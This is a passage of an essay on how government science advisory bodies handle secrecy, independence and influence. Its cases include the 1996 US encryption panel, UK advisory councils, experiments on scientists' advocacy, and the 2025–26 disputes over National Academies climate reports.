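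The preface to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes how the panel worked. Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to request the independent study in November 1993, and the Defense and Commerce departments paid for it. The Defense Department also had an interest in the outcome, since it includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Congress partly offset this by requiring the NSA and other defense agencies to cooperate fully.

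The panel's 16 members included a retired NSA official, a former telephone company executive, lawyers, and computer scientists from universities and industry. Kenneth Dam of the University of Chicago Law School chaired the panel. Thirteen members obtained clearance to see secret material, the last of them about five months after the first meeting.

The panel collected evidence in public and in secret. The full group met for 23 days, and smaller groups attended about a dozen more meetings. The panel heard public testimony at a privacy conference in San Francisco and at a session in Washington, and read nearly 100 e-mails sent in response to an online appeal. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, kept it informed of companies' views. Two privacy advocates passed on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. NSA officials arranged briefings for the secret part of the inquiry,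 although their agency had a large stake in the outcome.

Dam's acknowledgements also show how much a panel can depend on its staff. Herbert Lin, the study director, arranged briefings, prepared the agendas and turned members' thoughts into drafts. Dam wrote that the study could not have happened without Lin. There is no sign that Lin slanted the report, and the members stood by all of it. But a study director with strong views could influence a report at each of these stages, and most of that work would leave no public record.

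### Did the public need the secrets?

In 1982 Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, argued that the reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information itself, so the government cannot publish its reasons without doing the damage it wants to avoid. As an example of such damage, the panel's report says that Libya changed its codes and bought better equipment after press reports revealed that the United States had deciphered Libyan messages about a bombing in West Berlin.

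The panel accepted that some secrets were legitimate. It saw itself as a stand-in for well-meaning people who feared the worst, and tried to ask the questions they would have asked. After the briefings, the 13 cleared members agreed that the public could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified details. Officials dealing with a particular country need to know what its spies are doing, but a citizen deciding whether to support export controls needs to know only that some governments are friendly and others are not. The panel published its whole report without a classified annex, and the National Research Council states that it held back no finding or recommendation because of secrecy.

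This conclusion was useful because it answered the claim that critics would change their minds if they saw the evidence. Thirteen people had seen it and still recommended changing the policy. Their different backgrounds make this more convincing, because a panel of software executives would have been less able to reassure the intelligence agencies, and retired intelligence officers would not have reassured the companies.

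The panel admitted it could not tell whether information was missing because an agency had withheld it or because it did not exist. It gave two main reasons for thinking it had heard what mattered. Several members had worked with the agencies on secret matters, and nothing in the briefings contradicted their experience. The agencies also had a strong incentive to present their best case, so they could not plausibly claim later that another secret would have changed the panel's mind.

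The second reason is a good one, but it applies only to evidence that helped the agencies. The NSA had a motive to reveal a case in which export controls had protected an important source. It had much less motive to reveal that the controls had failed, or that it could already read most of the traffic it cared about. The former insiders were the main protection against such omissions, but their knowledge may have been out of date. Any missing evidence would probably have strengthened the argument for relaxing controls, so its absence does little to undermine the panel's recommendations.

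### What the panel recommended

The National Research Council's panel on encryption first recommended that it stay legal in the United States to make, sell and use any kind of encryption. It thought a ban on unescrowed encryption would be largely unenforceable, because people could encrypt a message themselves before sending it through an approved system. It also wanted Congress and the executive to develop policy through open debate and align it more closely with the market. A Council chapter on policy options attributed part of the dispute to the government's incomplete explanation of why it had rejected alternatives.

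The panel recommended relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. At the time, companies could easily export products with 40-bit keys, which are strings of 40 ones and zeros. The panel wanted to raise this limit to 56 bits, the key length used by the government's own Data Encryption Standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every 40-bit key. A single workstation had broken a 40-bit key in about a week. At that speed, a 56-bit key would take more than 1,200 years, although a well-funded attacker could use many faster machines. The panel considered 56 bits adequate for most commercial purposes for about a decade, and wanted the limit to rise as computers improved.

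In return, exporters would have to give the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under strict confidentiality agreements. The panel argued that disclosure would not weaken a well-designed product, because its security should depend on the user's key, not a secret design. The companies would have gained a larger market, while the agencies would have kept some controls and learned how the products worked.

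Policy then moved toward the panel's position. In November 1996, President Clinton issued Executive Order 13026, which transferred commercial encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. At first, the government let companies export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop ways of recovering keys, a condition the panel had not asked for. In January 2000, it allowed the export of most retail encryption products of any key length after a technical review. Software companies had lobbied for looser controls throughout, and strong encryption was spreading abroad anyway, so it is hard to tell from the order of events how much the panel contributed.

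### Openness or candour?

A panel loses little by publishing what it receives when the source has to cooperate. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in Europe must register its studies and accept publication, or give up the market. Congress ordered the defense agencies to help the encryption panel. Most Academies panels can only ask for material, and a company that objects to the public access file can decline to send anything. Even EFSA cannot publish material if the company withdraws its application before EFSA makes a final decision on the material's confidentiality.

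A panel that depends on volunteers may therefore have to read some material in private. It could still publish each document's title, who supplied it, what it covers and why it is secret. It could also let an expert whom the other side trusts read the document under a confidentiality agreement. The encryption panel noted that people can often sign such agreements more easily than they can get security clearance, so this option should be more practical for company secrets than for government ones. Private access would not satisfy critics like Hautala, who wanted the public to see the evidence, and a regulator that can require publication has little justification for offering a reading room instead.

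The case for private deliberation is separate, because a panel can publish all its evidence and still discuss it in private. Dam recalled that the encryption panel's members at first wondered whether they could talk to one another at all, and that they reached agreement through long discussion. This is one chair's account, but an NSA veteran and a sceptic of government would plausibly concede more in private. EFSA publishes somewhat more about its panels' work than Section 15 requires, including minutes and minority opinions. The Academies could do the same and still keep their discussions private.

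The encryption panel also set a precedent that other panels could easily follow. Any panel that reads secret material could state in its report whether it would have reached the same conclusions without it. If so, readers can judge the argument from the public evidence. Otherwise, the panel could identify the conclusions that depend on the secret material and ask a second group with the same access to check them.

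## What gives an advisory body influence with government?

It is unclear how much the 1996 encryption panel changed export policy, and most claims that an advisory body had influence are uncertain in the same way, because advisers are seldom the only people asking for a change.

### What counts as influence

The simplest measure of influence is whether a government adopts a recommendation. If a panel recommends a 200-metre buffer strip around genetically modified maize and the regulator then requires one, the panel can claim a success. Such cases are easy to count, but the count includes any recommended measure that the regulator had already decided to take.

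A report can also change how people argue. The regulator might reject the buffer strip but start asking every applicant how far its pollen travels. Anyone judging the report by the number of recommendations adopted would count this as a failure. A report may also go unread for ten years until a new minister needs a policy and uses it. The longer the delay, the harder it is to separate the report's effect from that of other events in between.

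Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body that chose most of its own subjects, had both quick and slow effects. Susan Owens, a Cambridge geographer who sat on the Commission, later wrote a history of its work from 1970 to 2011. In 1976 the Commission recommended a single inspectorate for industrial pollution of air, water and land. The government rejected this six years later, but created a similar inspectorate in 1987. In 1983 the Commission recommended phasing lead out of petrol, and ministers agreed the same day. The Commission may have had more influence on the inspectorate than on the lead decision, because campaigners had already been pressing ministers about lead for more than a year, but in 1983 only the lead recommendation would have looked like a success.

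Advice can also help a government without telling it anything new. According to *Public advocates, private advisors*, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology has both given presidents substantive advice and publicly supported decisions they had already made. Eminent scientists who endorse a president's plan may influence voters or Congress more than they influence the president.

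### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) sets out the leading theory of why governments use some advice and ignore the rest. It argues that the people meant to use information must see it as relevant, credible and legitimate. Information is relevant, or "salient", if it bears on a choice that somebody faces and arrives in time. It is credible if it seems to meet scientific standards, and legitimate if people think the process behind it was fair and took account of their interests and views.

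Cash and colleagues explain the three qualities by starting with one scientist and one decision-maker and then adding people. In the maize case, a lone scientist might send the regulator an excellent study of how maize evolved that doesn't help decide whether to approve a new variety. If a second scientist disagrees with the first about pollen, the regulator has to decide whom to believe. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they look at who the experts are, which organisation they come from and whether outside interests seem to have shaped the result. If the agriculture and environment ministries must decide together, each will want to know whether the scientists considered its concerns, and a ministry that feels ignored may reject a sound study.

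The theory draws on research into American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. Cash and colleagues conclude that advice usually fails if it falls below a minimum on any of the three qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, addressed questions that interested its authors more than the governments it was meant for, and those governments largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few of their scientists and perspectives. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the best-known statement of the theory, concludes that efforts to apply science are more likely to work if they improve all three qualities at once.

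That is difficult, because a step that improves one quality can damage another.

| What a panel does | What it may gain | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lets officials help choose the questions | Relevance | Credibility, if politics seems to have biased the science |
| Keeps its scientists away from officials | Credibility | Relevance, because officials no longer help choose the questions |
| Leaves out sceptics and unconventional experts | Credibility | Legitimacy |
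| Brings in many more groups | Legitimacy | Relevance, if the groups change the subject, and sometimes credibility |

A panel can reduce these losses by involving different people at different stages. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought regional groups together to help set its agenda, then left the analysis to a smaller set of experts.

The National Academies do not let a sponsor see a draft before outside experts have reviewed it, whereas the president's council can try out its recommendations on officials before issuing them. D. Allan Bromley, who chaired the council under President George H. W. Bush, sent draft reports to Cabinet members for comment. All 46 of the council's meetings under President Obama included a closed session, and Obama reportedly attended these fairly regularly. The council has far more access than an Academies panel, but a president's opponents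 have less reason to trust a report that the Cabinet has already commented on.

*Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (Blair, 2021) divides the problem further into six tests. Advice should be authoritative, objective and independent of vested interests to be credible, and relevant, useful and timely to suit Congress. Keeping lobbyists at a distance helps mainly with objectivity and independence. A panel could do well on both and still publish its report too late to inform a vote.

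The Harvard theory is useful for planning a study but hard to prove wrong. The three qualities depend on what the audience thinks, so when a government ignores a report, a researcher can always conclude that the report lacked one of them. A better test would be to ask officials what they think of a report before they decide what to do with it.

### Two American setbacks

The US Office of Technology Assessment tried to be acceptable to everyone. Congress created it in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees, and gave it a governing board split equally between the two parties. In a 1996 book, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office adopted neutrality to survive. The office served committees whose leaders disagreed with one another, and it could not risk making enemies of any of them, so its reports usually set out options and left the choice to Congress. In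 1994 Republicans won control of both chambers after promising to shrink government, and in 1995 Congress closed the office.

The office's neutrality may have left it without determined friends or enemies. Some conservatives were not convinced it was neutral, and resented its sceptical studies of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Critics also questioned its relevance, complaining that its studies took too long. One closure is not enough evidence to tell which of these mattered most, or whether a less neutral office would have lasted as long.

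In the second case, the agency that asked for the advice rejected it. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, to review the route by which most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market. A manufacturer using this route shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without running a clinical trial. In July 2011 the institute's panel concluded that this comparison could not generally establish that a device was safe and effective, because the earlier device might never have been tested for either. It recommended that the FDA develop a replacement. The FDA quickly responded that it did not think the route should be eliminated, and device makers also opposed the recommendation.

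The FDA had a real decision to make, the question was technical, and the panel was free to publish an unwelcome answer. That independence let the panel recommend replacing the route, but it didn't give anyone a reason to act on the recommendation. A regulator that asks how well a system works may be prepared only to repair it, and the FDA could not have replaced the route unless Congress changed the law.

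### Three letters to the prime minister

The most detailed evidence on why officials act on advice comes from Britain's Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister on questions that involve several departments, usually in a published letter. The Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021) followed three of these letters from drafting to government action. Mairead Ryan, a doctoral student on a six-month placement, interviewed 24 people for the review, including council members, their staff and the officials who had to carry out the recommendations.

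| Letter | What the government did | What interviewees thought mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Governing new technology, 2018 | Acted on all of the recommendations | The council consulted officials throughout, and one unit took charge of the work |
| Technology for care needs, 2017 | Acted on three of four | One policy team wanted the first three, while the fourth was unclear |
| Entrepreneurship education, 2016 | Acted on some, partly or fully | Responsibility for higher education was moving between departments while the council worked |

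Ryan identified eight differences between recommendations that led to action and those that did not. At the writing stage, the council did better when it had enough skilled staff, knew what it wanted to change, followed what departments were planning and involved the right officials early. Recommendations were more successful if they were specific and within the government's power. One official whose organisation collected data, for example, complained that a letter had not defined what counted as a small, medium or large company. Action was also more likely if someone promoted the letter after publication and if a particular team was responsible for acting on it.

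Publication alone achieved little. Interviewees in all three cases said the letters did not come up in conversation afterwards. One policy official read a letter, had nobody to discuss it with and moved on to other work. Another person had forgotten that a letter was public, though they might have put it on a website themselves. But someone involved in a more successful letter spent months visiting the Cabinet Office and Downing Street to explain what it meant and help officials argue for money.

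The letter on care needs also shows why adoption is a poor measure of influence. According to one interviewee, the policy team had helped the council come up with the three successful recommendations, "if not written for themselves". The council may therefore have been telling the team what it already wanted to hear. That could still be useful, since a letter from eminent scientists may persuade a prime minister who would not have listened to the team. But in that case the council would have influenced the prime minister and the Treasury rather than the team, which would in effect have been using the council to lobby inside government.

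The review's record of government action is also generous in places. The 2018 letter recommended a single place where innovators could get help with regulation. The government consulted on a digital guide and began building it, but officials had paused the project by the time of the review. Ryan warned that none of these actions necessarily resulted from the letters. Policy documents rarely cited their sources, and even when one named the council, interviewees disagreed about how much the letter had contributed.

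Another reason for caution is that the Government Office for Science supplies the council's staff, so it was reviewing part of its own work. Interviewees also had to remember events from three to five years earlier, and people in policy jobs were less likely to take part. Three letters are too few to show which of the eight differences mattered most.

Independence was one of 14 features that Ryan looked for, but it did not distinguish successful recommendations from unsuccessful ones. The same council wrote all three letters, and its independence probably changed little between them, so this result does not show that independence is unimportant. It does show that an equally independent body can succeed with one recommendation and fail with another.

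### Does taking sides cost credibility?

Many scientists believe that advisers who campaign will lose the trust that makes their advice worth having. Pielke argues in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, for example, that a petition signed by scientists made it impossible to get an authoritative independent assessment of Reagan's proposed missile defence programme. But the Office of Technology Assessment published studies of missile defence in the 1980s, so Congress had some independent advice. A single episode also cannot show what would have happened without the petition, which is why experiments are useful.

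John Kotcher had seen these worries at first hand during four years in communications at the National Academy of Sciences. In 2014 he and colleagues at George Mason University tested them on 1,235 Americans, the sample size given in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, by one of the researchers, explains that each person read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about his work.

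*Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) lists six versions of the post. Wilson reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, supported limits on emissions from coal power stations, or supported building more nuclear power stations. Only the nuclear post reduced his credibility, and Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes the fall as slight. People may have objected more to nuclear power than to a scientist having an opinion about it.

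The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. If the groups were of equal size, about 200 people read each post. A simple comparison of two such groups would detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations about 80 percent of the time, and smaller differences less often. Participants also rated every post as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test open support for a party.

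Zhang (2023) tested this in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election. In the summer of 2021, Zhang showed half of a sample of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement and the other half a message about the journal's new visual design. Zhang then asked all of them how much they trusted *Nature*.

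Among Trump supporters, seeing the endorsement reduced belief that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and belief that it was unbiased by 0.63. When Zhang offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the comparison group asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23 percent of those who had seen the endorsement. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly or did not change significantly, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of either candidate.

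Trump supporters who had not expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had endorsed someone. This suggests that a body with a reputation for neutrality has more trust to lose. But Zhang measured trust minutes after people read the message, so the experiment cannot show how long the loss lasts.

Milder political signals can also reduce a scientist's credibility. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Respondents rated strongly Republican scientists 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 percent less credible. The reductions were 9 percent for moderate Republicans and 7 percent for moderate Democrats. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results.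 Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republican respondents generally preferred moderately Republican scientists.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that people judged an environmental scientist who joined a protest against oil and gas drilling no less credible than one who only endorsed it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) points out that this trial included no scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest, so it could not measure how taking a side affects credibility. In the 2026 paper's two studies, people rated activist scientists as slightly less competent and more hypocritical than scientists who taught, did research or spoke to the public. When the activism involved civil disobedience, people also trusted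 the scientist's field less.

The most favourable result for advocates comes from the Netherlands. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 1,000 people a text on replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version, a scientist answered the question neutrally. In the other, he told readers to get rid of their tiles and added that he had removed his own. Readers found the advocating scientist slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more caring. However, readers who worried less about climate change tended to find him less credible than the neutral scientist, and the advocacy did not make people feel more inclined to change their gardens.

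| Experiment | People | What the scientist or journal did | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues, 2017 | 1,235 in the US | Supported climate policies | No clear change, except a slight fall for nuclear power |
| Zhang | 4,260 in the US | Endorsed a presidential candidate | Large fall among the other candidate's supporters |
| Alabrese and colleagues | 3,700 in the US | Posted political opinions | Fall of 7 to 39 percent |
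| Dablander and colleagues | 2,856 in the US | Joined a protest instead of only endorsing it | No fall |
| Thürmer and colleagues | 491 and 636 in the US | Engaged in activism | Small fall |
| van Sebille and colleagues | 996 in the Netherlands | Urged people to green their gardens | Small rise |

Supporting a policy therefore seems to do little harm to a scientist's credibility, unless the policy is unpopular. Supporting a party or candidate does much more harm, mostly among people on the other side. Across everyone Zhang analysed, belief that *Nature* was well informed fell by an average of only about 0.27 standard deviations. But if trust in an advisory body falls three times as much among one party, the body's funding is at risk as soon as that party controls it.

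All of these experiments measured the opinions of the public or, in part of one study, of journalists. None asked ministers, legislators or their staff, who may know an adviser personally and have other reasons to listen. Only Zhang studied an institution, the journal *Nature*, which has no duty to advise a government. Eos noted in its report on Kotcher's experiment that people might react differently if an institution were the advocate. No experiment has tested an academy that backs a particular policy, a case that falls somewhere between Dr Wilson and *Nature*.

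### The dismissal of David Nutt

For a government's own adviser, the minister's trust may matter more than the public's. When Alan Johnson dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs in 2009, they disagreed about whether Nutt had been advising or campaigning. In the previous year and a half, ministers had rejected the council's advice twice, moving cannabis into a stricter legal class and keeping ecstasy in the strictest one. Nutt had then given a lecture comparing these drugs with alcohol and tobacco.

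In Johnson's defence, ministers answer to Parliament for drug laws, and they may consider policing, public opinion and the message a law sends, as well as how toxic a drug is. People also pay more attention to the chair of the official drugs council than to other professors. If the chair keeps disputing a decision after ministers have made it, the public hears two official messages about the same drug.

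Nutt was giving an academic lecture on the council's subject. Ministers were free to reject the advice, but rejecting it did not make the evidence wrong. If advisers must stop discussing their evidence once a minister rejects their advice, the public cannot tell whether a policy follows the science or departs from it for other reasons.

Both positions are reasonable, partly because the same lecture could be both a summary of evidence and a criticism of the law. A ranking of harms that puts alcohol above ecstasy implies that the legal classes are wrong, even if the speaker never asks for a change. The current British code of practice is closer to Nutt's position.

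The case is weak evidence that speaking out reduces an adviser's influence. Ministers had rejected the council's advice on cannabis and ecstasy before the lecture, so staying quiet had not persuaded them. But the dismissal did end Nutt's official route to ministers, and some council members resigned in protest. It may also have made other advisers more careful about what they said in public, though that would be hard to measure.

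### Which conditions recur?

The best-supported condition is that someone in government must be willing and able to act. The more successful recommendations from the Council for Science and Technology each had a single team in charge. The FDA was unwilling to replace its device rules and could not have done so without Congress. Johnson's department did not want to reopen the law on cannabis. An adviser can look for a willing and able official before starting work, but advisers who only ever give advice that suits such officials will seldom challenge anyone.

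Timing also mattered in several cases. The council did better when it knew what departments were planning, and the Royal Commission's proposal for an inspectorate succeeded only after the government changed its mind. Advice has an advantage when lawmakers are already working on a bill, as they were when California's report on frontier AI appeared. A body that lasts for decades can give advice early and wait until the government is ready to act on it, whereas a temporary panel has usually disbanded by then. Somebody else then has to keep drawing attention to the panel's report, and the British letters suggest that this rarely happens by itself.

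The evidence for other conditions is thinner. The evidence that precise recommendations, skilled staff and publicity matter comes mainly from the review of three British letters. The idea that neutrality can leave an adviser without defenders is based on the case of the Office of Technology Assessment. The Royal Commission's closure in 2011, when a new government was cutting public bodies, gives this idea some support, but budget cuts could explain both closures.

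Separation from lobbying was not enough to secure influence in these cases. The device panel was independent of the FDA and the manufacturers, and the FDA still declined its main recommendation. British committee members reported little government steering in the 2015 survey, but that freedom did not oblige ministers to follow their advice.

Only some kinds of influence require expertise to be kept separate from lobbying. Lobbyists don't need this separation, because they can offer governments votes, money or publicity, or threaten to move a factory abroad. An advisory body can't do any of this, but it can offer an answer that people on both sides of a dispute might accept. They have little reason to accept it from a body they think works for their opponents. The experiments on partisanship support this argument, but only indirectly. A direct test would compare how officials from opposing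 parties use the same advice when it comes from an independent panel and from a group with a stake in the decision.

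## Why were the US National Academies accused of advocacy in 2025 and 2026?

Both sides of a dispute have reason to accept an academy's answer only while they think the academy works for neither side. In 2025 and 2026, leading Republicans argued that three pieces of climate work showed the National Academies were working for the other side. In July 2026, President Trump told officials to consider barring the Academies from receiving federal money.

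Critics often treated the three as one scandal, but different people asked for, paid for and wrote them, under different rules.

| | Greenhouse gas review | Climate chapter for judges | Extreme weather report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who asked | Nobody outside the Academies | The Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, as joint publishers of a manual | The National Science Foundation, in 2023 |
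| Who paid | The Academies, with donors' money | A federal agency and a foundation had paid for the previous edition | Two federal agencies, two foundations and an investment banker |
| Who wrote it | An Academies panel | Two Columbia University researchers | A 15-member Academies panel |
| Who reviewed it | Outside experts | Outside scientists and judges, plus staff | Outside experts |
| Conflict rules | The Academies' own policy | Decisions by the committee overseeing the manual | Section 15 and the Academies' policy |

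### The greenhouse gas review

In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" underpinned its authority to regulate them. On July 29, 2025, the agency proposed to rescind the finding. The Academies announced on August 7 that they would review the evidence, and they published the review 41 days later, on September 17.

The fullest case against the review is Comer (2026), a letter to the National Academy of Sciences from James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee. It draws on nearly 1,500 pages of records that the Academies gave the committee. Two days after EPA's proposal, Marcia McNutt, then the Academy's president, asked a donor, Carol Cicerone, for money from an endowment fund that bears her name. McNutt wrote that the repeal "would mean the end to federal investment in CO2 reduction" and that EPA was relying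 on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". Cicerone supported using the fund for a report to EPA "on the continuing need for CO2 reduction". A staff memo requesting money for the review listed Congress and "the Courts" among its audiences.

These emails are the strongest evidence against the Academies. The donor described what the report would conclude before a panel had met, which comes close to the foregone conclusion that the Academies' rules forbid. But neither McNutt nor Cicerone wrote the report, so the emails are weak evidence of how the panel reasoned, though they are good evidence of what the Academy's president wanted. Naming the courts as an audience is also less damning than it sounds, because opponents of a major EPA rule nearly always sue.

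Comer's source does not support another of his charges, that the Academies had decided the answer at the start. He says the press release announcing the review called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote cites the release of September 17, which announced the report after the panel had reached its conclusion.

The evidence for the complaints about membership is mixed. Staff had promised in their memo to leave out people whose strong public positions "could be viewed as politically-driven", yet according to Comer many members had taken public positions that matched the report's findings. He also says that members had disclosed current ties to organisations with a financial interest in the subject, and that the Academies did not publish these ties. But the two members whose conflicts the Academies declared unavoidable both owned oil company shares, so not everyone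 on the panel stood to gain from stricter climate rules.

The Academies also kept the scientist Inez Fung off the panel because her work raised concerns about bias, then chose her to review the panel's draft. That choice is defensible because a reviewer cannot write the conclusions. But outside review is supposed to catch what a panel would rather overlook, and a reviewer who shares the panel's leanings is less likely to do that.

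Section 15 did not apply, because no federal agency had an agreement with the Academies for this study. The Academies followed their own conflict-of-interest policy instead. They have refused to give Comer the minutes of closed meetings or the staff's notes on members' possible conflicts, citing privilege and the First Amendment. Even if Section 15 had applied, it would have required them to release only a summary of each closed meeting, not the minutes.

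The review can be defended on the grounds that EPA had a decision to make and scientific evidence was relevant to it. If the Academies could speak only when an agency asked, an administration could avoid unwelcome advice by not asking. Joseph Henry, the early Academy president who refused to volunteer advice, might have replied that the Academy had to wait to be asked if it wanted to be trusted. EPA finalised the repeal in February 2026 anyway, so the review put the Academies' reputation at risk without changing the decision.

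The "very biased report" in McNutt's email was a July 2025 review by five researchers for the Department of Energy. Two environmental groups sued the department, alleging that it had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, from which the Academies are exempt, by having the researchers work in secret. A judge ruled in the groups' favour, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Condemns Climate Working Group Sham* (2026).

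The released emails contain no evidence about whether greenhouse gases cause harm. The evidence of harm comes from decades of measurements by scientists who had no part in the review. The Academies could still have made their report harder to attack by paying for it from general funds and leaving the policy consequences out of the request to the donor.

### The chapter for judges

The second dispute raises more serious questions about process. Since the Supreme Court decided *Daubert* in 1993, federal judges have had to check whether scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. To help them, the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education arm of the federal courts, has published the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence since 1994. Pielke's *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges* reports that the Academies joined for the third edition, in 2011, with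 money from the National Science Foundation and the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. More than 3,000 federal judges have received the manual, and courts have cited it in over 1,700 opinions.

The fourth edition, published on December 31, 2025, added a chapter on climate science. By then cities, counties and states were suing fossil fuel companies over climate damage, and judges were likely to consult the chapter in those cases.

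In September 2026, the House Judiciary Committee's Republican staff released emails about the drafting. Pielke, who had coined the term "stealth issue advocate" and now works at the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, quotes them at length. In December 2022, an adviser to the Academies invited Michael Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on a law review article he and colleagues had published in 2020. Burger directs Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law and is also a lawyer with Sher Edling, the firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the companies. He agreed and proposed writing the chapter with Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, two of his co-authors on the article.

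Burger disclosed his part in the lawsuits. On March 6, 2023, the judicial center told Burger, Wentz and Horton that the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual thought it "inadvisable for Mike to author" the chapter. The center asked Wentz and Horton to continue. It also passed on the committee's warnings that attributing climate impacts to particular sources is difficult and that discussing the law might introduce bias into the chapter.

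The next day, Burger assured Wentz and Horton that he would keep contributing "behind the scenes". In April, Wentz sent Horton a draft with Burger's edits and comments, and three days later she said she had changed the legal section in response to both men's comments. In November, she told the judicial center that she and Horton "drew heavily on our past work with [Burger]". The committee's staff say she did not mention that Burger had commented on the draft.

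Pielke first accused Burger of being a ghost author in March 2026, after finding that more than 40 percent of the chapter's text on extreme events was copied or lightly reworded from the 2020 article. Wentz answered in The Wall Street Journal that "None of the text was written by Mr. Burger" and that the borrowed passages came from sections she and Horton had written. Pielke thinks the emails contradict her.

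They do show that Burger edited the draft after the committee had asked him to step aside. They are weaker evidence of how much of the published text he wrote, and the overlap with the 2020 article cannot settle this, because Wentz and Horton also co-wrote that article. Academics often ask colleagues to comment on a draft, and the chapter's acknowledgments thanked Burger. But a judge reading the acknowledgments would not have learned that he worked for a firm suing oil companies, according to *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026), a National Law Review opinion article by a forensic accountant.

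The committee acted on the conflict Burger disclosed, but it kept his two colleagues and a text based largely on his article. Nobody seems to have checked who was editing the drafts. The Academies had also invited a lawyer with active cases in the first place, and the released emails do not show how they chose him.

The chapter's peer review was also less independent than it could have been. At Wentz's suggestion, the judicial center let Michael Gerrard, another colleague at the Sabin Center, review the chapter. The judicial center's research director wanted a second reviewer of similar standing from elsewhere but had not found one. Another reviewer, Donald Wuebbles, had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in climate cases. In the chapter's defense, Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide* argues that outside scientists, judges and staff of both institutions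 reviewed it under the same standards as the rest of the manual. Brenda Eskenazi, a co-author of the manual's chapter on epidemiology, also described extensive anonymous review. Review by many people can improve a chapter's science without revealing who helped to write it.

Critics also object that lawyers can cross-examine an expert witness but not a manual that the judge reads in chambers. Federal evidence rules, which courts tightened in 2023, bar experts from overstating what their methods can support, and the National Law Review contributor argues that a guide to those rules should meet at least the same standard. He thinks the chapter presented disputed modelling as settled and played down its uncertainty. Columbia Law School counters that the chapter discussed in detail how confidence varies between different kinds of climate finding. Independent climate scientists could settle this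 by comparing the chapter with the research it cites, without needing to know who edited it.

### Why did both publishers withdraw it?

Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general asked the judicial center to withdraw the chapter on January 29, 2026. They argued that the new section "would be the final nail in the coffin of American-produced energy" (Clark, 2026, *Republican AGs want climate science removed from judicial manual*). This argument is about the chapter's consequences and would apply even if the chapter were accurate. Four days later, 22 of them urged Congress to investigate the center and potentially defund it (Wentz and Horton, 2026, *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*). The center removed the chapter on February 6.

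McNutt refused to take the chapter off the Academies' website. People who wrote other parts of the manual protested in an open letter that the attorneys general were challenging the independence of the courts, and 16 Democratic lawmakers asked the center to restore the chapter. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan, who had written the manual's foreword without reading the chapter, told senators in July that the center withdrew it because so many people thought it was slanted.

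The judicial center withdrew the chapter about a month before Pielke published the charge that Burger had made unattributed contributions to it, and almost eight months before the emails came out. But the House Science Committee has written that the manual's publishers retracted the chapter after those contributions were revealed. The center already knew of Burger's conflict, so it may have had its own doubts, but the public record before the removal consisted mainly of political complaints.

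The Academies took the chapter down on August 7 under a new president, Neil Shubin, less than three weeks after Trump threatened their funding. They announced an independent review of the procedures behind it. Clark (2026), in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*, quotes them as saying the review is about the process "and not about the validity of climate science". The Academies promise never to withdraw an approved report, but Shubin has said the chapter followed a different process from their ordinary reports, according to Heins's *An Old Climate Lawyers' Legacy*, a commentary critical of the chapter.

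That difference may help the Academies explain the failure, but it also shows a gap in their safeguards. Section 15 applies to advice for federal agencies, and the judicial center is part of the courts, so the law probably did not cover the chapter. Judges who saw the Academies' name on the book had no reason to suspect that the chapter might fall outside the law.

### The report on extreme weather

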